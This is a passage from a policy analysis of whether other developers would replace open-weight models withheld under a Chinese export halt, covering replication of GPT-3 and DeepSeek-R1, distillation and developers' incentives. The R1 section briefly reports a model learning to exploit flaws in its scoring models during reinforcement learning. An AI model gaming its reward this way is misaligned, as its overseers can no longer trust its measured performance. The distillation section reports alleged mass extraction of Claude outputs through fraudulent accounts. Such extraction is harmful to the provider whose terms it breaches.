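Commercial motives are one influence that developers share when deciding whether to release open models. Openness won Chinese laboratories foreign users but cost them revenue, according to ChinaTalk. If the users stopped being worth the lost revenue, several laboratories might close their models in the same year. Developers also respond directly to rivals. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a two-period game in which a developer that opens its model too far in the first period loses the second to a competitor, while one that is certain to lose anyway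 does best by opening its model as far as it can. A ban that removed Chinese competitors could therefore make American developers more or less willing to publish their models. It is hard to say which, because a leader might feel less pressure to publish while a weaker firm might see an unserved market.

Rules can also shift many developers at once, because every developer under the same law faces the same legal threshold for openness. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a developer that chooses how open to be relative to such a threshold, giving up revenue in return for benefits such as a better reputation.

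It is less clear whether governments would copy a ban. China's draft borrows its compute threshold from American rules, but that is a much smaller step than copying a halt. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. More than seventy companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged policymakers in July not to prohibit them (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Nvidia supplies chips to many developers, so at least one shared supplier was pushing for release.

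To see what a common influence does to the example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an event that stops all releases, such as an international agreement or a frightening accident. Call this chance s. The formula becomes

P = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With p = 0.2, P is 65 per cent for twelve developers and 41 per cent for four, and no number of developers can raise it above 70 per cent. The ban's effect depends on what causes the event. If the event would have been just as likely without the ban, the ban lowers P from 65 to 41 per cent. If only the ban could have triggered it, because other governments copy the first, the ban lowers P from 93 to 41 per cent.

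Part of this drop occurs because each developer's overall chance of releasing has fallen from 20 per cent to 14. Raising p to bring that chance back to 20 per cent isolates the effect of correlation. P is then 69 per cent with twelve developers and 52 per cent with four, so the ban lowers it by 17 percentage points, compared with 34 when decisions were independent. If all developers make the same choice, P is 20 per cent with either number, and the ban has no effect on it. Correlation therefore means that a release is no longer almost certain when there are many developers, and that removing most of them lowers its probability by less.

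A common shock can also turn a delay into a permanent stop. If each developer again has a mean wait of 24 months, and an event ending all open releases arrives after twelve months on average, the chance that a release comes first is N / (N + 2). That is 86 per cent with twelve developers and 67 per cent with four. Because the ban lengthens the wait for a release, the event has more time to happen first. When it does, nobody ever releases, so m/N no longer describes the average wait.

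### A leader, and developers that depend on others

Developers also differ in what they can build, and the size of the difference depends on the test. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on biological troubleshooting before releasing it in August 2025, and the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models from China's DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. On that narrow measure, withholding any one of these open models would have changed little.

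Now suppose that one of the twelve developers is a year ahead and publishes its model as soon as it is ready. The other eleven reach the same capability twelve months later, and each waits an average of 24 months before releasing. Without a ban, the first release is immediate. If the ban removes the leader and seven others, the first release from the remaining four comes after an average of 12 + 24/4 = 18 months. If it removes only the leader, the delay is just over 14 months, so most of the 18-month delay comes from losing the leader and less than four months from losing the other seven. If the leader is in another country, the ban adds no delay.

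If the leader also waits 24 months on average, the first release without a ban comes after about 11 months, and a ban that includes the leader delays it by about seven more. The most capable developers may be even more hesitant. On 1 September 2026, the top four models in a ranking reproduced by Mozilla were closed, and the next four were open. A foreign developer that already has a stronger closed model doesn't need to catch up, so it could release the weights as soon as it chose to, but it might never do so.

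A ban could also stop releases from some developers that appear to be independent competitors. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an organisation that builds mainly on successive models from another developer may reach a "dead end" if those releases stop. If two of the four remaining developers rely on the banned country's models in this way, only two count as independent, so P falls from 59 to 36 per cent and the expected wait doubles from six months to twelve. This would happen gradually, because the last published weights would stay useful for a while.

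### What the model needs from evidence

Suppose a halted laboratory would have published its model today. If K independent developers remain, all of them g months behind, and each then waits m months on average before releasing, the expected delay is

g + m / K

With g = 12, m = 24 and K = 4, the delay is 18 months, as in the earlier example. Doubling the number of developers would cut the delay by three months, and halving the gap would cut it by six. With no gap, the delay would depend only on the number of developers and their willingness.

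An estimate of K should exclude organisations that cannot train a comparable model without the banned country's weights, and should count developers that would stop together as less than one each. Developers' willingness to release models, which sets p and m, is harder to observe. Past releases took place in a market with Chinese competitors, and a developer that gives away its second-best model may never publish its best. The value of g should be the time a developer needs to match the particular capability that the halt withholds. Commey cautions that the lag between release dates differs from the time a particular user needs to obtain a working substitute, which nobody has yet measured.

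## Attempts by other laboratories to repeat a published approach

If China or any other country halted exports of its best weights, foreign laboratories would still have the published papers, the older open models and, under rules like the Chinese draft, remote access to the new ones. Laboratories have been trying to reproduce each other's models since 2020, so there is evidence of what they can achieve with such material. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have strong closed models and do not need to copy others' methods, so this evidence matters for the other developers who might publish weights.

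### GPT-3, whose weights stayed private

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a May 2020 paper but never published the weights. Outsiders knew the method and could later pay to use the model, but anyone who wanted their own copy had to train one. A halt would create a similar situation. The researcher Ben Cottier traced what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities on GPT-3 and eight similar models.

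DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but kept its weights private. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and Meta gave it only to researchers whose applications it approved. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it started from random weights, used the same architecture and scored within two per cent of the original on the same benchmarks. The volunteer collective EleutherAI had also tried to reproduce GPT-3, without success. In November 2022, thirty months after the paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

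Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Both figures are rough (the first could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million), but Meta clearly spent less. Meta had newer chips, up to six times as efficient, and could draw on two more years of public research and software. Its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

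The main obstacle for everyone else was a lack of compute, followed by a shortage of skilled people. A more skilled team could manage with less money. With $2 million for computing, a team would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have made more mistakes and still succeeded, and about four people with two years' experience between them would have been enough. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because raw text was cheap and researchers had published most of the important methods.

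DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but they didn't know how useful it would be. Cottier guessed that without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, nobody else would have found either result for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months. A halt on exporting weights would not withhold this kind of knowledge if foreigners could still try the model through an API.

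OPT-175B also changed how the capability spread. It was a successful replication by a company willing to share it, and it widened access more than the private models before it. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, laboratories before that had mostly obtained such weights by developing variants in their own research. Afterwards, most people who had them were using weights that someone else had replicated and shared.

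### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier without explaining its training method. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first applied reinforcement learning to this model without any worked examples, producing an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, at first up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to twice that. A program compared the final result with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran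 the code against test cases. The program also rewarded the model for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but no person or second model judged the reasoning itself.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0 (leaving the format reward aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy,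 which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually needs a second model of similar size to predict the rewards. GRPO saves the memory and computing that this takes.

If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek attributes part of this gain to the mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in V3's original training data, which let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

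R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a natural style, and fine-tuned the base model on them. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek sampled many answers from this model, kept the correct ones, and assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others for a second round of fine-tuning.

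The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and added general requests, such as writing tasks, which other models scored. DeepSeek used these scoring models only in the final 400 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit their flaws. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, gives a similar reason for the order, which is that such rewards are feasible only after the earlier stages have made the reasoning solid. In the survey's description, the second round of fine-tuning starts from the model that had just been through reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's appendix, it starts again from V3-Base, so a team that followed the survey would be using a different method.

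DeepSeek counts 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for all this, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes training the base model, V3, which the company had earlier put at 2.788 million hours, about 19 times as much. Neither figure includes the experiments beforehand.

A laboratory that wanted to repeat R1 could read the learning rates, batch sizes and reward rules, some of the prompts, and the number of questions in each subject (26,000 in mathematics, for example). DeepSeek did not publish the questions, the 800,000 training examples or the training code. Laboratories that tried to reproduce R1 early had less information, because much of the detail came late. The cost figures, for example, first appeared in September 2025, when *Nature* published the work.

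### Reproductions that began from Qwen

The first reproduction took days. In TinyZero, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley applied the method to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 learned to try, check and revise combinations for less than $30 of computing. A model with half a billion parameters did not learn to do this. TinyZero confirmed the basic effect, but only on a toy problem.

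Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild the missing data and code. It used 512 H100 chips to generate solutions to public mathematics problems with R1, and later published a set of 350,000 checked reasoning examples. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on that set with a single server of eight chips, scored 52.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's own model of the same size. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, the Qwen model scored 89.0 and DeepSeek's scored 93.5. Open-R1 thus reproduced the transfer of R1's ability to a smaller model, which required access to R1.

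Two teams tried the harder part, reinforcement learning at a larger scale without examples from R1, starting from the 32-billion-parameter base model of Qwen2.5. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent on AIME 2024 using its own method on a Qwen model of that size. Hu, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reached 48.1 per cent in about a tenth as many training steps. They used PPO, so the result does not depend on GRPO.

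Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, first ran plain GRPO and scored only 30 on AIME 2024. After several changes they reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, though steps are a loose measure of compute because teams can put different amounts of work into each one. The last change, discarding questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, added eight points. The gap between 30 and 50 gives some idea of how much a competent team still had to work out after reading the first report. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, worth 3.3 points each, so scores of 47, 48.1 and 50 differ by less than one question.

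These results are weaker evidence about a halt than they seem. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team came from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, and the DAPO team from ByteDance and Tsinghua, so the two most demanding reproductions happened inside China. All four projects also started from Qwen instead of building their own base model. They showed that other teams could repeat a late stage of training, which for R1 had cost a small fraction of what its base model did.

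Some of the improvement may have come from Qwen itself. Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding a small Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama or for Olmo, an American open model. They could not have taught the Qwen model any mathematics, so they presumably brought out habits that Alibaba's training had already instilled. The effect could be smaller on the general 32-billion-parameter base, because the experiment used a model specialised in mathematics.

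The French company Mistral AI provided better evidence for foreign replication in June 2025, five months after R1. Its *Magistral* report describes repeating the central step, reinforcement learning, on Medium 3, a model Mistral had trained itself. It used a modified version of GRPO and no examples from anyone else's reasoning model. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8 to 73.6 per cent, not far below R1's 79.8. Mistral kept the weights of that model private and published those of a smaller one.

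### Models trained from the beginning outside China

Several organisations outside China have passed the larger test of building a base model, and have published much of their recipe. The table compares their models with two Chinese ones, using figures from *GLM-5* (2026), by the start-up Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Tsinghua, and from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The compute column gives estimates for the main training run, based on the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D.

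| Model | Developer and release | Parameters in use per token (total) | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities, September 2025 | 70 billion (70 billion) | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, United States, November 2025 | 32 billion (32 billion) | 6 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | Arcee, United States, January 2026 | 13 billion (400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
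| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, United States, March 2026 | 12 billion (120 billion) | 25 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China, February 2026 | 40 billion (744 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China, 2026 | 49 billion (1.6 trillion) | 33 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ |

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, discloses the most. It published Olmo 3's training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training records, so another laboratory could in principle repeat the training. Ai2 put the cost at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. The reasoning version came out ten months after DeepSeek's R1 and has far fewer parameters, but its score of about 77 per cent on AIME 2024 was close to R1's.

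Ai2 trained Olmo 3 partly on reasoning examples generated by Chinese models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nvidia, which publishes much of its data along with its methods, has also used text from Qwen and DeepSeek models in training its Nemotron series. Neither developer needed Chinese weights as a starting point, so both would count as independent in the sense used earlier. A halt would make it harder for them to use newer Chinese models in this way, though they could keep using the old ones or switch to other open models.

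Arcee, a small company, trained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. It spent about $20 million on a family of four models, including salaries and data. That is less than half of Cottier's estimate for the cost of the computing behind GPT-3, even though Trinity Large took about four times as much arithmetic. Many companies and governments could afford to spend this much, but it bought only about a seventh of the compute in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run.

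A large amount of compute does not guarantee a capable model either. The Swiss team behind Apertus used nearly as much as Z.ai did for GLM-5 and published its data and methods in full, but its model was far less capable than the best open models. The team had aimed for legal compliance and coverage of more than a thousand languages, and it did not put the model through the long reinforcement learning that makes recent models good at programming and multi-step tasks.

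### What the 2026 reports disclose

The technical reports for the leading Chinese models are long and specific about architecture. DeepSeek gives V4-Pro's number of layers (61), the number of sub-networks in each (384 plus one shared), the peak learning rate, the size of each batch of data and the schedule for lengthening the training texts from about 4,000 tokens to a million. An experienced team could write the code for a similar network from this description, or simply inspect the published weights and software.

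The data is described in much less detail. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and a list of categories, including mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers. DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated web text, but it does not name its sources or give the share of each category. *GLM-5* gives more detail on method. For example, Z.ai used classifiers to find useful pages among mediocre ones, and increased its stock of unique code by 28 per cent. A reader learns what kind of filter to build, but would still have to collect the text, build the filter and find the right mixture by experiment.

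Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model when it came out in July 2026. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the weights and a technical report within weeks, and both appeared. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the company described how it collected the training data but did not release the data, so nobody could reproduce the pipeline from scratch. The weights also carry a more restrictive licence than the engineering code, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the 47-page report.

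That code is the unusual part of the release, because developers had often kept such work private. Diogenes counts six repositories, which include programs for K3's new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones) and for moving data between chips when the sub-networks are on different machines. One improvement limits the range of a single quantity so that the chips' fastest circuits can handle calculations that previously needed a slower method. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that the new architecture yields 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute, though "intelligence" has no standard unit. If the claim is even roughly right, the code and the report save imitators a good deal of money.

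Training environments are harder to share. A model learns to act as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, by practising on simulated computers where a program can check the result. Moonshot's training used 51 million of these sandboxes, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and the software that ran them is public. A laboratory that downloads the software still has to supply a large number of tasks and a reliable way to score each one. Working with Countdown puzzles or competition problems that have a single numerical answer is poor preparation for that.

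The reports describe failures selectively. DeepSeek admits that V4's training was repeatedly unstable, with sudden spikes in the error, and that returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the sub-networks and found two remedies. One was to choose the sub-networks for each token with a slightly older copy of the weights, which slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was switched on. The other was to cap certain values inside the network. DeepSeek does not say how many spikes there were or how much computing they wasted, which a laboratory planning its own run would want to know.

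Some of DeepSeek's engineering advice could save a newcomer from errors that are hard to notice. Chips often fail in large clusters, and DeepSeek's scheduler can also interrupt a job to make room for a more urgent one. Restarting unfinished answers from the beginning would gradually fill the training set with short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the model produces it and resuming each answer where it stopped.

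Z.ai published several of its unsuccessful experiments. In one, it replaced full attention in alternate layers with a version that uses less computation because it covers only nearby text. Even after further training, the model scored 30 points lower on a test of long documents. Other laboratories can now skip that experiment. However, reports rarely include abandoned full-scale runs, which are more expensive mistakes.

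### Distillation as a second route

A laboratory can also come close to another model's capability by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. The laboratory does not get the stronger model's weights and still needs a base model, but its model can skip much of the trial and error by which the stronger one learned.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama base models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, whereas a Qwen model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47 per cent. For a small laboratory with access to a good teacher model, training on that model's answers was evidently cheaper and more effective than repeating the reinforcement learning.

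How much a student model can learn from a teacher model depends on the kind of access. A remote service normally returns only the text the teacher generated. Someone with the weights can also see the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative token, which gives the student much more information to learn from. DeepSeek used this method internally for V4. It trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then had a single student write its own answers while more than ten specialists supplied their full probabilities for each token. A halt on exporting weights that exempted APIs would deny foreigners these probabilities but still let them obtain the text.

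In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it alleged that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the activity through technical records, which outsiders cannot check. It also has a commercial and political interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips.

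Chinese officials have rejected American accusations of this kind as groundless. DeepSeek had already responded to an earlier suspicion that V3 had learned from OpenAI's models. In the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic text. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This statement covers only one base model from 2024, not what any company later did with Claude.

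Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, they do not show how much Claude contributed to the Chinese models. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to distil R1 into small models, and would add very little to V4's 33 trillion training tokens. Well-chosen examples can matter even in small numbers, particularly for teaching a new skill, and MiniMax's alleged total is far larger. Still, such exchanges could not replace base training or the engineering that went into it.

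Foreign developers can distill Chinese models just as Chinese developers can distill foreign ones, and the Chinese draft's exemption for remote use would let them continue. They would be reproducing an existing capability, and would fall behind again when the model they had distilled was improved. Tighter controls on distillation would affect how long they took to catch up.

### Which parts of a recipe transfer

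Laboratories have reused each other's published architectures at nearly full scale. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small component picks out the earlier tokens that matter so that the model need not compare each token with all the others. Z.ai added it to an already trained model by training on about 20 billion more tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 944 billion, and found little difference from full attention on tests of long documents. Although Z.ai is Chinese, like DeepSeek, it worked from public material. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and a design close to DeepSeek-V3's. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

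A borrowed design can need adjustment. When Z.ai combined another of DeepSeek's techniques, a compressed form of attention, with a newer training algorithm called Muon, the model did worse than with a more conventional design. Z.ai recovered the loss by applying Muon separately to each of the network's attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens. It also changed the number of heads, because DeepSeek had chosen that number to suit the H800 chip. Kimi K3 uses a method called Per-Head Muon, which sounds like a similar fix. K3's later training, in which a single student model learns from nine specialists, also resembles V4's. Laboratories that read each other's reports seem to be settling on similar methods, although they may have arrived at some of them independently.

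Teams outside DeepSeek have also repeated reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using models from three billion to more than a hundred billion parameters. At the upper end, the American start-up Prime Intellect trained its 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3 on 512 H200 chips in late 2025, but it used Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air as the base model. Mistral is the clearest case of a foreign developer using its own base model. There is no comparable public reproduction for long agent tasks at the scale Moonshot describes.

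Laboratories outside China have successfully trained base models from documented recipes, using between one and two trillion trillion operations for the American models in the table and about six trillion trillion for the less capable Apertus. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly ten trillion trillion. Nobody outside China has yet published a model that follows the 2026 reports at that scale and matches the result. An attempt would require a large private stock of data, and some of the reports' advice might not carry over. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why its two remedies for unstable training work, so a laboratory with a different design could not rely on them.

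## How many developers could and would release comparable models

To replace models withheld under a halt, an organisation needs the computing power to train comparable ones, the skill to use it well, and a reason to release the weights. About a dozen organisations had trained models at a large enough scale by mid-2025. At least as many now have a model close to the best open ones, but fewer publish their model's weights, and most of those that do are Chinese.

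### Developers with enough compute

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. The researchers went through recent releases from companies with large numbers of chips, then searched benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models for any they had missed. Where a developer had disclosed the model's size and training data, or the chips and time it used, they calculated the compute from those figures. Otherwise they often inferred it from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

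A halt applies to developers, and only 12 of them made the 33 models. Seven are American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. The first three made 19 of the models. ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai are Chinese, and the other two developers are Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

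By November 2026 Epoch had not extended this list past mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 30 notable models above the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. These figures also count models, so the number of developers would be smaller. Possibly none of the models would be Chinese, since Epoch knew of no released Chinese model above that threshold in October 2026.

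Compute is a poor guide to who can match the open frontier, however. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are missing even from the list at 10²⁵. By the usual rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, and the main run for V4-Pro fell just short of it. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which again gives about 3 × 10²⁴. Epoch's threshold therefore misses developers that build capable models on modest hardware. The companies on the list have had enough chips for runs like these since 2025 or earlier.

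Lowering the compute threshold doesn't solve the problem. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch's figures for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. These models cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to train, so the threshold is too low to distinguish a national frontier effort from a well-funded university project.

### Developers near the open frontier

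In August 2026 four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The same month Fortune (2026) named Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab as the most notable recent American challengers, but said that American releases had generally not matched Kimi K3 in scale or in appeal to developers. Fortune also cites Hugging Face's finding that the "largest and most capable" open model was Chinese in almost every month of 2026. The Manhattan Institute reports this finding only in terms of parameter count, which is a weaker claim because a larger model is not necessarily better.

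Seven Chinese companies publish weights at or near this level. Tencent released the weights of Hy3 on 6 July 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. DeepSeek has published its V4 models and Xiaomi its MiMo-V2.6 series, and MiniMax also releases weights. Alibaba published Qwen3.5 in February but has withheld the weights of its latest flagship.

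More Chinese companies could join them. Stanford HAI says Baidu gave up a closed strategy and began publishing the weights of some flagship models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the food-delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips. If the claim is correct, the United States could not rely on its chip controls to limit the number of Chinese developers.

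Developers elsewhere have released many open models, but most are smaller or older. Meta published Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and the stronger Muse Spark Open in October. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025 and Mistral Large 3 from December 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's parameters. Google offers its open Gemma models alongside the closed Gemini series, and Ai2 publishes its Olmo series. According to AI World, Nvidia had more than 1,000 public repositories on Hugging Face by June, making it the site's largest contributor. But a repository can hold a small specialised model or a dataset, so the count is weak evidence of Nvidia's place at the frontier.

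Governments in Switzerland, South Korea, India and the Gulf also back national models. Public funding gives these projects a reason to publish that does not depend on sales, and taxpayers may expect to see the result. So far the projects, including Switzerland's Apertus, have added few models that could replace those at the open frontier. Aramco's model is the only one from the Gulf on Epoch's list.

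In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) give a broader count of organisations that release open language models. They track 13 in China, nine in the United States and two in Europe, choosing models for their prominence, regardless of capability. The list omits Meituan, the American company Arcee and the Swiss team. They assign each organisation to a region by its headquarters, which they call an imperfect proxy. They put Israel's AI21 Labs under the United States and Hugging Face, a French-American company with its head office in New York, under Europe. Whether a halt applies to a developer depends on which country's law binds it, and some companies are subject to the laws of more than one country.

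OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI could also release comparable models, because they have closed models at or above the open frontier. Together with Meta, Thinking Machines and the seven Chinese companies, that makes 13 developers with a model near the open frontier in autumn 2026. The count involves some judgement. Stricter criteria might exclude MiniMax or Thinking Machines, and looser ones would add ByteDance, Baidu, Meituan or Mistral.

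### Why American laboratories hold back

At least four of the 33 models on Epoch's list have public weights: Llama 3.1-405B from Meta, Nemotron-4 340B from Nvidia, Mistral Large 2, and Grok-2. xAI published Grok-2's weights about a year after launch, when the company had a stronger model. That share, about one in eight, is a rough guide to how often developers publish models of that size, but it is much lower than the rate in China. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish theirs.

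The Manhattan Institute says the leading American laboratories are reluctant to publish their models' weights partly because they fear distillation, which published weights would make easier. That fear has grown with the success of Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In September 2026 several agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned that Chinese firms were distilling models on an "industrial" scale.

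Revenue gives them a stronger reason. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* gives Epoch's underlying estimates of $65 billion a year for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for ByteDance, the highest of the six Chinese firms. Low prices and few paying users in China explain part of the difference, but open weights also contribute because they let other companies sell the same model.

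Z.ai quickly lost business to competitors after it published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash. It began selling access to the model the same day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models and hosts. A day later, twelve competitors were offering the same model there. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on the marketplace fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Its daily volume dropped by 70 per cent, even though total use of the model grew by 17 per cent. A company with $65 billion of revenue from access to its models would risk far more by publishing its weights than Z.ai did.

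Developers also consider the risk of misuse when deciding whether to release a model, especially for their strongest models. OpenAI ran biological tests on gpt-oss-120b partly because of this risk. After the Commerce Department's June order on remote access to two of Anthropic's models, the company could hardly have published their weights without a confrontation with the government.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory withholds a model for safety or to protect its income, because withholding it can serve both. Releasing a weaker model can also earn the laboratory goodwill with little risk to its safety goals or income. The motive matters for estimating who would fill a gap mainly because it affects what would change the laboratory's decision. Better safeguards might persuade a developer worried about misuse to release a model, but would not persuade one that depends on selling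 access.

Governments could also change the incentives. The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress protect laboratories from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, provided they also publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories have asked for the protection, so they might accept the condition. But the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones without exposing the companies' best methods, a range the institute itself describes as narrow.

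### What pays for open releases

Companies that publish weights usually earn their money from something else. Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Alibaba and ByteDance can recover some of the cost of their models through cloud services, advertising and other businesses. Nvidia sells the chips that many open models run on, so it can profit from a model it gives away. Ai2, which also publishes weights, is a non-profit.

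Start-ups that do little except train models have had to improvise ways to earn money. Z.ai earned 74 per cent of its 2025 revenue by installing models for government bodies, state enterprises and banks. This work was profitable but slow to expand, and 张 reports that its share of revenue fell to 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026 as Z.ai moved towards selling online access. DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models, and other hosts receive the rest. But its costs are so low that its gross margin on access to the V4 series is an estimated 70 to 80 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for Z.ai.

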